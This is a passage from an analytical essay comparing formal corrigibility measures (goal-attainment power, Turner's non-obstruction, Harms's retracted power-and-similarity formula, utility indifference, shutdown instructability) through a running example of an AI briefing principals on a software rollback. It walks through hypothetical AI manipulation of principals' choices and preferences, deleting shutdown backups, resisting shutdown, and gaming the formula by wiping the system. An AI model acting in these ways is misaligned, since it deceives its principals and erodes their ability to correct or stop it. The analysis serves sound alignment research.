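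The exponent also means that the score can rise when fewer principals get what they want. Heitzig and Potham's conditions require the score to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, and a slanted briefing can cause such a shift. Suppose confusing labels mean that principals press the right button only 75% of the time, whichever software they want. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, and the score is 0.17 bits. A briefing that explains "keep" well and "roll back" badly might raise the probability for "keep" to 100% and lower the probability for "roll back" to 40%. The sum is then 1.16 and the score 0.21 bits, although the share of principals who get what they want has fallen from 75% to 70%.

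With ζ = 1, the same briefing would lower the score from 0.58 bits to 0.49, but the conditions rule out ζ = 1. The AI would still do better to explain both buttons properly, which would score the full 1 bit. It has reason to prefer the slanted briefing only when a fully clear one is impossible or would require giving up something else it values.

### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect goal-attainment power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and what then happens. An observer who watches events without knowing the person's goal learns this many bits about it on average. They prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

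Floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's real behaviour ≤ empowerment

- The floor is a number calculated from goal-attainment power. If people usually reach the goals they pursue, an observer can guess someone's goal by looking at which goal came about. The more often this guess is right, the more information the events must contain. This step assumes that the observer starts with even odds and that no two goals can come about together.
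- A goal affects events only through the person's actions, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions contribute.
- Empowerment is the maximum over every way of acting, including the person's real one, so it comes last.

In the running example, the four quantities start out equal and then separate when the AI misleads its principals:

| Quantity | Before the briefing | After the misleading briefing |
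|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| Goal revelation | 1 bit | 0.010 bits |
| Information in real behaviour | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees some goal revelation, and goal revelation guarantees at least as much empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two counterexamples that neither guarantee holds in reverse.

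In the first example, a person has three steps in which to act and wants to enter one of four rooms. The AI can either lock the rooms and connect a board of seven switches, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. If the AI connects the board, the person can flip one switch or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories. If it opens the rooms, the person can enter any one of them at any of the three steps or stay outside throughout, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13.

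| What the AI does | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the switches and locks the rooms | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Opens the rooms and freezes the switches | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

An AI that maximised empowerment would lock the rooms. Adding switches or steps would strengthen its preference for locking them. Letting the person signal with the switches would not reverse the ranking for an AI that maximised goal revelation, because the person can reveal at most 2 bits about which of four equally likely goals they have.

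The second counterexample concerns goal revelation. Suppose an interface has one button for each of two goals. Each button works 90% of the time, and both produce the same failure the rest of the time. Someone then swaps the wires without telling the person using it.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching either goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
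| Wires swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

When the interface doesn't fail, the outcome is the opposite of what the person wanted, so an observer who knows about the swap can still work out their goal. An AI that maximised goal revelation would therefore have no reason to fix the wires. The swap does lower goal-attainment power, which depends on whether the person gets the goal they are pursuing. If the AI told the person about the swap, they could press the other button and their chance of success would return to 0.9.

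### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible goals, and always took the action most likely to reach their goal. The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

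Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest of the 50 in 57.8% of environments, while goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from the 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. When the floor and goal revelation disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

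These figures probably overstate how well the measures would agree in practice. Every result in the simulation was also a possible goal, so nothing corresponded to the useless switches, and no interface had its wires swapped. The simulation also had no AI that spoke to the person or tried to change their behaviour, so it provides no direct evidence about manipulation.

A second lower bound on goal revelation could help people detect steering in a deployed system. It is calculated from how often people reach the goal they were pursuing and how often they would reach it by chance. In the running example, all the principals get the software they want before the briefing, compared with 50% by chance, and the bound is 1 bit. After the misleading briefing, only 51% do, and the bound drops to 0.0003 bits. Calculating the bound requires knowing what each principal wanted, which a record of button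 presses does not show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound only to monitor a system, because rewarding the system for a good reading would corrupt the measurement. They do not claim that maximising any of their quantities would be safe.

### Preference shaping leaves the score unchanged

When the briefing changes what the principals want, as in version two of the running example, the AI still considers both goals. A principal who wanted the careful software would get it by pressing "roll back", and one who wanted the fast software would get it by pressing "keep". Both capabilities are still 1, so the score is still 1 bit.

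A more accurate model of people would not change this. The score counts every candidate goal equally, whether or not anybody has it, so the AI does not have to guess what people want. The hundred principals whose wants the AI has changed therefore get the same score as a hundred people of whom 99 had always wanted the update.

The chain of bounds does not help against preference shaping either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide an interaction into stretches of time. They assume that the person's goal is settled before each stretch begins and stays the same throughout, and that the probability of each goal does not depend on what the AI does. These assumptions exclude preference shaping within a stretch. The person's goal may change between stretches, but the proof does not cover the cause of the change, so nothing in it rewards preventing preference shaping there.

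If a designer judged the result by what each principal wanted before the briefing, the score would fall to 0.03 bits. But it would fall just as far if honest advice had changed 49 minds, which is also true when the decision at nine o'clock is counted as the action.

The difference between steering and preference shaping matters more when the AI's score covers later months. In the earlier variation where the fast software leaves more options open next month, getting 99% of principals to keep the update raised average empowerment by 0.49 bits. If the principals can use all those options reliably, goal-attainment power rises by the same amount each month.

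If the AI adds up its scores, misleading the principals lowers its total by 0.97 bits at the time of the choice, and it needs about two months to make up the loss. Changing what they want causes no initial loss, so the AI is 0.49 bits ahead after one month. An AI that could do either would have a reason to choose preference shaping.

The AI that Heitzig and Potham describe would not foresee this gain. It plans as if people's goals were drawn uniformly at random at every step, whatever it has done. This removes the incentive, but the AI would predict people's behaviour badly whenever their goals are stable or unevenly distributed. It would also have no reason to avoid changing what people want as a side effect of something else.

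Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are likely to have. This could bring back the incentive to manipulate them. Suppose "roll back" fails half the time and the AI weights each goal by the share of principals who have it. If 50 principals want each version, the average chance of success is 75%. If the AI persuades enough of them that 99 want the fast software, the average rises to 99.5% without the AI repairing the button. Repairing it would raise the average to 100%, but persuasion might be easier.

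### Turner's non-obstruction condition

Turner proposed a related condition that considers each goal separately. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person at least as able to achieve every goal in the set as leaving it off would:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in the set

Here V is the payoff the person can expect from pursuing goal P, given how the AI behaves. The comparison case is the null policy, in which the AI is left off and does nothing. Turner would measure V in both cases over a limited period, such as a year, and would allow small losses.

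If "off" means that the principals receive no briefing, the misleading briefing violates this condition. A principal who wants the careful software is certain to get it without the briefing but has only a 2% chance after the briefing. The condition also rules out the trade that ζ = 2 rewarded, in which one goal's chance of success rose from 75% to 100% while the other's fell to 40%. Non-obstruction, unlike goal-attainment power, does not let the gain on one goal make up for the loss on the other.

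The non-obstruction test is easier to satisfy in other ways. If principals would press the right button 75% of the time without help, an AI that fully explains "keep" and does not mention "roll back" passes as long as it makes nobody worse at rolling back. A silent AI also passes. Turner acknowledges that the comparison can be too lenient. If another AI would have killed everyone anyway, an AI that kills them first counts as non-obstructive. One reader asked what happens if people who leave this AI off would switch on a similar one, which would make the comparison almost meaningless. Turner replied that "off" should mean what people could reasonably achieve on their own, perhaps over a month.

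In Turner's example, he asks an AI to help him choose shoes, and he would end up with the blue pair whatever preferences he started with. He concludes that the AI is probably manipulating him. This informal test would catch preference shaping as well as steering, because it starts from what he wanted before the conversation. It would also flag honest advice if the blue pair were the cheapest, most comfortable and best made.

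The formal condition does not catch preference shaping. It depends on what would happen if a person pursued each goal, and after version two of the briefing, a person who pursued the careful software would still get it. Turner doubts that "unwanted manipulation" is a precise enough idea to define directly, and expects a good theory to account for it indirectly, through the goals that people become less able to achieve. This indirect approach works for principals who press the wrong button. But principals whose wants have changed can still achieve everything they could before, so a designer who objects to the AI changing them needs a measure of the change itself.

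## Harms's formula: rewarding empowerment and penalising changed values

In 2024 Harms published a formula for corrigibility that includes such a measure. It rewards an AI for increasing its principal's power and reduces the reward if the AI changes what the principal values. Harms called the formula "assuredly wrong" from the start, and in 2025 he withdrew it after finding that it could reward an AI for ruining the world. It is still worth examining because it scores choice steering and preference shaping separately. Several objections to it also apply to any measure that compares what people want with what they would have wanted without the AI.

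### Power as the difference a person's values make

Harms counts a person as having power over some part of the world, such as what she eats, if her values affect it through her actions. His measure compares two cases. In one, the person acts on her own values, and in the other she acts on values drawn at random. Her power is how much better the first case turns out, judged by her own values:

Power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

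- v is the person's set of values, which gives a number to every outcome.
- v′ is a second set of values, drawn at random.
- d is the outcome if she acts as someone with values v would.
- d′ is the outcome if she acts as someone with values v′ would.
- E means the average over everything uncertain.

Under the formula's assumption, anyone who read the person's mind would find v′ in both cases, so her own values v can affect the outcome only through her actions.

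Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, whose servants can bring her pizza, cake or broccoli. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values these at 80, 10 and −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered only 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Alice therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time, and her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from random values, each dish would be equally likely and her meals would be worth 13.3 on average. Her power over her diet is the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, it would be about 56.7.

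Suppose the servants read Alice's body language and always bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders. She eats pizza every night, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference. Harms first considered comparing a person's action with doing nothing, but dropped the idea because of cases like this. An AI that rearranged the world to suit Alice as soon as she did anything would have scored well, even though it didn't matter what she did.

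A commenter asked whether the AI would have a reason to steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy, for instance by getting Alice to order pizza every time. Harms replied by supposing that the AI forces her to order pizza whatever her values are. Her order and her meal are then the same in both halves of the formula, so her power is 0.

| Alice's situation | Value when she acts on her own values | Value when she acts on random values | Power |
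|---|---|---|---|
| Careless servants | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Perfectly obedient servants | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Servants read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| The AI forces her to order pizza, and servants bring it | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the third row, Alice really gets pizza worth 80, but the formula gives 13.3 because it has the servants read v′ instead of her real wishes.

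### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

These figures are for one particular set of values. To get a person's overall power, Harms averages over many sets of values that she might have had. He draws both v and v′ from a distribution that gives more weight to simpler values and that the designer fixes in advance.

Harms explains the problem with drawing v′ from the person's actual values instead. If everyone knows that Alice loves pizza, v′ would always equal v, the two halves of the formula would be identical, and her power would be 0 however well her servants obeyed. An AI could then raise her score by making her tastes less predictable. Measuring the information in people's real choices has the same fault, because an AI could gain by persuading everyone to choose by tossing a coin. With a fixed distribution, the AI gains nothing by making people's real values more or less random.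 Harms admits that weighting by simplicity is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

In the running example, suppose the software a principal wants is worth 1 and the other version 0, and the fixed distribution gives each preference a probability of one half. Before the briefing, a principal who acts on her own values gets 1. If she acted on values drawn from that distribution, she would get the right software half the time, for an average of 0.5. Her power is the difference, 0.5.

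After the misleading briefing, principals get only 0.51 on average by acting on their own values, and they still get 0.5 by acting on random values. Their power, the difference between the two, has fallen to 0.01. It would be 0 if the briefing had misled everyone who wanted the careful software.

Power stays at 0.5 when the briefing changes what the principals want, because the formula, like goal-attainment power, doesn't depend on how many principals have each preference. Harms noticed this gap and wrote that an AI which only maximised power would have no aversion to brainwashing and would entirely reshape its principal's values if this increased the principal's power.

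### Adding a penalty for changed values

To close the gap, Harms compares the principal's values with what they would be under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. His measure, sim (for similarity), is 1 if the two distributions of values are identical and approaches 0 as their overlap shrinks. Unlike the power score, sim uses the values that people probably have.

Harms also uses the null policy to define empowerment, which in his sense is a gain in power and has nothing to do with channel capacity:

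Empowerment (Harms) = power under the AI's policy − power under the null policy

Manipulation = (1 + any loss of power) / sim − 1

Corrigibility = empowerment (Harms) × sim

Harms had earlier sketched a scoring rule that deducted 200 points from the AI for manipulation. He dropped the fixed penalty because almost any action has a tiny chance of changing someone's values and would therefore incur it.

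One simple way to calculate sim is to take the smaller of the two shares for each preference and add them up. Under the null policy, 50% of the principals want each version. After preference shaping, 99% want the fast software and 1% want the careful software, so sim is 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. The table below assumes that the principals already understand the buttons, so they have a power of 0.5 without the AI's help.

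| What the AI does | Power | Gain in power | sim | Manipulation | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent or briefs fairly | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleads principals about the buttons | 0.01 | −0.49 | 1 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Changes what they want | 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Does both | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.51 | 1.92 | −0.25 |

The manipulation score registers both misleading the principals and changing what they want. The corrigibility score, which the AI would maximise, does worse. A fair briefing and one that changes what the principals want both score 0, because a gain of 0 multiplied by any similarity is 0. An AI that misleads the principals and changes what they want scores higher than one that only misleads them, because multiplying a negative gain by a similarity of 0.51 brings it closer to 0.

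Harms multiplied the two terms because he saw no obvious way to weigh them in a sum. He asked how much change in someone's values 15 units of empowerment would be worth, and what the units would be. With a product, both terms have to be high for the score to reach its maximum. But a product still lets one term make up for the other, so a large enough gain in empowerment can offset the penalty for changed values.

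Suppose the buttons have no labels, so without the AI the principals press at random and have a power of 0. The AI can give a short explanation, after which 70% of principals press the right button whichever version they want, for a power of 0.20. Or it can give a long, enthusiastic course, after which 95% press the right button, for a power of 0.45, but the course leaves 99 in 100 preferring speed.

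| What the AI does | Gain in power | sim | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Long course that changes what principals want | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The AI would choose the long course. It would score even higher if it could teach the buttons equally well without changing anyone's preferences, so the trade-off arises only when teaching them that well also changes preferences.

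The result also depends on how the designer calculates sim. Harms suggests basing it on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. That gives 0.53, and the AI still chooses the course. But the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives 0.20. The course would then score only 0.09, and the AI would give the short explanation.

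### Objections to comparing values with the null policy

Harms pointed out that sim penalises welcome changes as heavily as unwelcome ones. Someone who discusses the history of philosophy with an AI may revise her values in a way she endorses, and the formula discourages that conversation. If something the AI did had already altered the principal's values, the formula could even reward the AI for brainwashing her into unlearning what she had learned.

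Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can define manipulation in a way that would help with alignment, argued that the plan was worse than Harms admitted, since even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty applies to changes in what someone values for its own sake, not to changes in their plans. The AI could tell him that a store is closed, and he would no longer want to go there. But it should not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs. In another of his examples, he was driving home and took a detour after learning that an accident had closed the road, but his way of judging outcomes had not changed.

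This distinction helps the formula avoid penalising honest advice. Suppose a principal values carefulness, and the AI truthfully tells her that the older software has a serious fault and makes more errors than the update. She presses "keep" instead of "roll back", but she values carefulness as much as before, so sim stays at 1. If her earlier decision were treated as the start of the action, as in the nine o'clock example, this advice would count against the AI. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his criticism, but said the distinction is still too complex and abstract for him to build into the kind of AI he works on, whose motivations would resemble those of a human brain.

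Harms added an exception to his pig example that lets the AI tell the stories if it needs them to counteract some other pressure and bring his values closer to what they would have been without it. The formula measures only how far the principal's values end up from the comparison case, so it permits an emotional campaign that pushes them back towards it.

The penalty can also stop the AI from protecting its principal. Suppose that, if the AI did nothing, a company's advertising would leave 99 of the hundred principals preferring speed. The principals ask the AI to block the advertising, and if it does, they remain evenly divided. Their values then differ from those they would have under the null policy, so sim is 0.51, whereas letting the advertising through would give a sim of 1. When a commenter raised this problem, Harms agreed and said it was worse than the commenter had suggested. The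 AI couldn't even let its principal use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, the AI might itself manipulate the principal on behalf of whoever would have done so in its absence.

It is also unclear what would happen if the AI did nothing. Harms thinks the principal would probably switch off an AI that never acted and build another. If that replacement would gradually change the principal's values, the original AI would have an incentive to make the same changes itself.

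The same commenter said corrigibility had seemed attractive because it promised to avoid the need to understand human values, but asked how designers who do not understand those values could stop an AI from manipulating them. Harms conceded that his AI would need at least a rough understanding of its principal's values to avoid disrupting them. He still saw an advantage in not having to specify those values before building the AI. The formula therefore gives up part of what option-preserving objectives set out to achieve, because its sim term requires a guess about what the principal wants, even though its power term does not.

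Another commenter suggested that no separate penalty is needed. If a corrigible AI does what its principal currently wants, it won't manipulate a principal who doesn't want to be manipulated. Harms disagreed. Suppose that on Monday he wants to become, by Tuesday, someone who wants to exercise, but he does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that acts on its estimate of what he wants might make the change anyway. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. He also warned that an AI confident it knew what its principal wanted might not shut down when told to.

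### Comparing one moment at a time

Harms's main answer to these objections is to shorten the period being compared. He imagines an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with a probability of one in 10³⁰, does nothing for that minute. The AI compares the principal's values now with what they would be if it had frozen for one minute. One idle minute would hardly ever lead the principal to replace the AI, and it would give an advertiser little time. The AI could build a fortress when asked. Over the years, the principal's values might come to differ greatly from those of someone whose AI had never acted, but sim would stay close to 1 in each minute.

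This change also responds to a wider problem with time. Harms had considered scoring the AI separately at each moment and averaging the results. But an AI scored this way might refuse to shut down, because the principal's later selves would lose a powerful servant. It might also keep making paperclips because the principal's earlier self had asked for them, even if she repeatedly said she had changed her mind. Harms therefore preferred to put most of the weight on the present, using the AI's best guess of the current time.

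Comparing values over a short period greatly reduces the penalty for gradual preference shaping. Suppose the AI takes a week, or 10,080 minutes, to move the share of principals who want the fast software from 50% to 99%. The share changes by about 0.005 percentage points per minute, so sim in each minute is about 0.99995. Increasing the gain in power by one part in 20,000 would be enough to offset this penalty. Each new comparison starts from values that the AI has already shifted, so the earlier changes no longer count. A conversation whose effects appear only days later could also go unpenalised. Harms suggested adding a smoothed penalty that would also cover the principal's recent past and near future, but he did not work out how wide the window should be. A longer window would catch more of the gradual changes, but it would bring back more of the original difficulties.

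### An influence budget for each instruction

A commenter made a different proposal, which treats some influence as appropriate but limits how much. The AI should consider the straightforward ways of carrying out an instruction and how much each would change the principal's values, then avoid approaches with an unusually large effect. If the principal asks it to teach her philosophy, it should influence her about as much as an ordinary philosophy lesson would, without trying to keep her from changing her mind or to win her over with subtly chosen explanations. If it is unsure how much influence she wants, it should ask her.

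This would remove the penalty on requested teaching, because the comparison case becomes a typical lesson instead of an idle AI. Harms called the idea promising but worried about how an AI might use such a budget. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI allowed to exert some influence could sell that influence to the propagandist and stay within its limit.

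The direction of the influence matters as well as its size. Suppose an ordinary briefing on the update changes what five principals in a hundred want, some in each direction. A budget of five would rule out the briefing that changes 49 minds. But the AI could still move five principals towards the fast software in each briefing, and over many briefings it could change most of their minds.

### How the formula could reward ruining the world

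In 2025 Harms found a more serious flaw while working through a toy problem that another researcher had asked him about. The formula's definition of power subtracts the value of what happens when the person acts on random values, so an AI can raise its score by making that outcome worse.

Harms had assumed that the AI couldn't exploit this. In the subtracted case, the AI sees only the random values v′ and an action that matches them. It doesn't know v, the values the formula uses to judge the outcome, so it can't aim to make things bad for v in particular. But it can make things bad for almost all values at once. It can also tell when to do so, because a person's mind and actions always match in the subtracted case and usually don't in the other.

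In the running example, suppose the AI can also wipe the whole system, which would be worth −1 to every principal, and can tell which version a principal really wants. Its rule is to wipe the system if she presses the button that matches what she wants, and to obey if she presses the other button.

1. In the subtracted half of the formula, the mind and the action both come from v′, so they always match. The AI always wipes the system, and the average value is −1.
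2. In the other half, the action comes from v and the mind from v′. They match half the time, which is worth −1, and differ half the time, in which case the AI obeys and v gets 1. The average is 0.
3. The power score is 0 − (−1) = 1.

An AI that simply obeys scores 0.5, so this rule scores twice as high. The worse the AI can make the outcome, the more it gains. For example, if wiping the system were worth −100, this rule would score 50.5.

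Real people mostly press the button that matches what they want, so the AI would wipe the system for nearly all of them. It would obey mainly in the hypothetical cases that the formula includes. The sim term would not prevent this, because the AI can ruin things for people without changing their values. Harms concluded that his formula rewards an AI for becoming incorrigible, taking over the world and making it terrible by the standards of as many values as possible, potentially including torture.

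He considered two repairs. One is to drop the subtracted term and maximise only the average value people get when they act on their own values. The other keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values for the AI to read in that half, so that the person's mind and action no longer always match there. The running example gives these scores:

| What the AI does | Original formula | No subtraction | Third set of values |
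|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every press | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wipes the system when the press matches what the principal wants | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both repairs make obedience the better choice here, but Harms was not satisfied with either. Without the subtraction, an AI that received an ambiguous instruction would have more reason to do whatever serves most simple values. Gathering power might serve most of them, so the AI might do that until the principal clarified the instruction. Adding a third set of values complicates the formula and keeps the subtraction. Harms also doubted that the formula captures what people mean by power. He recommended discarding it except as a cautionary tale.

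Harms said that no other researcher who read his work appeared to have noticed the problem, but that few people had checked the mathematics closely. His original text mentioned a related worry, that an AI could increase power by making worlds optimised for one set of values bad by the standards of others. He wrote that this probably needed more thought.

### What Harms still defends

Harms has retracted the formula but not the broader proposal, which is to train an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. He still thinks corrigibility is simpler than human values, and that a near miss is more likely to be recoverable. For example, an AI that is mostly corrigible might notice that it was planning to work against its principal, leave a note for its developers and shut itself down. He still opposes combining corrigibility with other goals, because the AI's drive to achieve those goals could overwhelm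 its corrigibility.

But he became less confident that developers could make an imperfectly corrigible AI fully corrigible by gradually fixing its flaws, a process he had pictured as a ball rolling downhill. He now warns that a small change to an AI's software may not produce a small change in its corrigibility, and that the next improvement might require an entirely different design. He also expects visible problems to disappear before the underlying ones do, as when a mechanic stops an engine from making a noise without knowing what caused it. The mechanic can test-drive the car to check, but testing a very powerful AI by running it could be catastrophic.

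In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded conversation with Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute, Harms defends corrigibility as the most plausible route to superintelligent AI that people can control. Gillen doubts that attempting corrigibility would make such a system behave better on a sufficiently early try. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms, reports that Harms calls the approach "extremely dangerous" and thinks slowing down AI development would be much wiser, if possible. Harms also said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time.

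Training for corrigibility doesn't necessarily require a formula. In June 2025, before the retraction, Potham and Harms listed five groups of training methods. Only one is built around a mathematical corrigibility score, for which they cited Harms's earlier work. Another trains a language model on examples of corrigible behaviour. Harms had already said in 2024 that he would trust people to spot subtle failures in concrete cases more than he would trust an equation.

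Potham and Harms give an example involving persuasion, in which a principal orders a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history to educate the principal. They call this a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it. Their target is therefore far from ordinary ethics, and they separately propose technical limits on harmful actions that would apply whatever the principal ordered.

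A commenter worried that a collection of such examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that the AI would learn one of them by chance. Harms accepted that the collection would start as a hodgepodge. He would begin with a narrow set of familiar tasks, try to identify everything that counts as manipulation in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers would then gradually allow it to do more. In the running example, developers would have to decide which briefings about a software update are slanted before labelling any.

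## Removing the AI's stake in what the principal decides

Developers would have less need to label slanted briefings if the AI had no reason to write them. An AI that does equally well whichever button the principal presses gains nothing by influencing the choice. Several researchers have tried to give AI systems goals with this property, which would spare designers from defining manipulation.

Suppose the AI in the running example scores 10 if the principal keeps the update and 6 if the principal orders a rollback and gets it, because the faster software completes more work. After a fair briefing, half the principals press each button and the AI averages 8. After the slanted briefing, 99% press "keep" and the AI averages 9.96. The AI therefore gains 1.96 on average by slanting the briefing.

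### Utility indifference

Utility indifference adds compensation to the AI's score whenever the principal makes the decision that would otherwise lower it. Stuart Armstrong proposed the method in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. Carey and Everitt define the compensation as the score the AI expects if the principal lets it continue, minus the score it expects if the principal stops it. In the running example, that is 10 − 6 = 4. A rollback now scores 6 + 4 = 10, the same as keeping the update, so the AI scores 10 after either briefing.

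The compensation also covers any damage the AI does to the rollback. Suppose the AI can delete the backup that a rollback needs, which frees some storage and raises its score under "keep" from 10 to 10.2. If the principal then ordered a rollback, it would fail and score 0, so the compensation would rise to 10.2. The AI would score 10.2 whichever button the principal pressed, so it would delete the backup.

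More generally, before the button is pressed, the AI acts as if the principal were certain to let it continue. Carey and Everitt list three failures that Soares and colleagues identified: the AI has no reason to maintain equipment needed only for shutdown, to avoid building subsystems that resist shutdown, or to make sure people give it the right instruction.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a further problem in which the AI can gain by deceiving itself. Its compensation depends on how well it expects to do if it continues. If it could convince itself just before a shutdown that it was about to score 1,000, it would receive matching compensation.

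### Path-specific objectives

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) avoids the problem with the backup. The AI calculates its score as though something outside its control had set the principal's decision, and it gives some weight to each possible decision. With equal weights, it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 after either briefing, so it has no reason to make a rollback more or less likely. It still has a reason to prepare for one. Deleting the backup would lower its score to 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.1, so it keeps the backup.

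Carey and Everitt treat this as a special case of a path-specific objective, an idea they credit to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022). The designer maps the routes by which the AI's actions affect its score, then chooses a variable to protect. The AI gets no credit for effects that pass through that variable. Causal indifference protects the principal's decision, but a designer could protect the principal's preferences instead. The choice matters in the running example:

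| What the AI does | Nothing protected | Preferences protected | Press protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs fairly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Misleads principals about the buttons | 9.96 | 9.96 | 8 |
| Changes what they want | 9.96 | 8 | 8 |

If the designer protects only the principals' preferences, the AI calculates its score as if half of them still wanted each version, so it gains nothing by changing what they want. But it can still gain by misleading them, because this changes which button they press without changing what they want. If the designer protects the button press, the AI gains nothing by doing either.

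The AI also loses nothing by influencing a protected variable. If changing what principals want happened to help with some other task, the AI would have no reason to avoid it.

### What an indifferent AI puts in its briefing

Since the fair and slanted briefings both score 8 when the press is protected, something else must determine which one the AI writes. The AI may have learned to write from product announcements, which open with the improvements and leave the faults to the end. A slanted briefing may also be slightly shorter. If omitting the new errors saved effort worth 0.01, the AI would omit them, and 99 principals might press "keep" even though the AI had nothing to gain from the result.

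Another part of the AI's training could bring back the motive to manipulate the principal. For example, if principals rate each briefing before they press a button and give cheerful ones higher ratings, the AI has a reason to make its briefings cheerful. Protecting the button press does not prevent this, because the reward for a good rating does not depend on the press.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference gives the AI no incentive to inform people properly. They prove that both kinds of indifference can produce an AI that people can reliably stop, but only under certain assumptions. One is that an indifferent AI will leave people in a good enough position to ask for a stop when they need one. An accidental slant violates this assumption.

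### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt's own standard, shutdown instructability, makes the quality of the person's decision part of the requirement. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could shape the conversation so that the person doesn't ask to stop, or it could open a new chat window after they ask. Their causal diagram contains this chain, in which each item affects the next:

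AI's first action → person's request → AI's response → whether the AI stops → value to the person

In the running example, these are the briefing, the press, what the AI does about the press, whether the rollback happens and how well the result suits the principal. The diagram can also have other arrows, because what the principal wants affects both the request and the value of the result, and the AI's first action can directly affect whether it stops, for instance if it creates subsystems that ignore the request.

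Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the AI is certain to stop if the person asks, even in situations where the person would not in fact ask.
- **Vigilance:** the AI ensures that the person asks it to stop whenever stopping would be better on average than continuing, given what the person knows.
- **Caution:** stopping the AI leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

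Without caution, an AI could make itself indispensable, and even a well-informed person would never ask it to stop.

They prove that an AI that meets all three conditions has an average value to the person of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop and an obedient AI does so. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The AI's average value is therefore at least that of always stopping, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

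In the running example, a rollback counts as stopping and has a value of 0. Keeping the update is worth 1 to a principal who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't. The AI obeys every press.

| What the AI does | Principals who are vigilant | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs fairly | 100 | 0.5 |
| Misleads them about the buttons | 51 | 0.01 |
| Changes what they want, judged by their new wants | 100 | 0.99 |
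| Changes what they want, judged by their old wants | 51 | 0.01 |

The misleading briefing violates vigilance, because 49 principals press "keep" when a rollback would suit them better. The average value alone does not show this, because it is still slightly above 0.

Whether preference shaping passes depends on which preferences the designer uses to judge the result. All the principals are vigilant and do better than after a fair briefing when judged by their new preferences, but 49 of them fail when judged by their old ones, as they would after a change they welcomed. Carey and Everitt accept that their conditions allow an AI to influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown. An AI could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as letting it continue was still better for them than stopping it.

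They also write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definition of vigilance seems to guarantee less than this, because it judges the principal's request by what she knows. Suppose 30% of updates contain a hidden fault that makes them worth −1 to everybody, and the rest are worth 1. If the AI never mentions the fault, keeping an update is worth 0.4 on average as far as any principal can tell, so a principal who presses "keep" is vigilant every time. But if the AI had told her which updates had the fault, she would have rolled back the faulty 30%, and the average would have been 0.7.

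### Obedience and non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that manipulates a user's request, works out what the user really wants and then does the opposite of what the user asked. In the running example, an equivalent AI would trick every principal into pressing the wrong button and then install the version each one wanted. All hundred would get the right software, so their goal-attainment power would be a full 1 bit. But the AI would have disobeyed all of them, and a principal who just wanted it to obey would have been better off stopping it.

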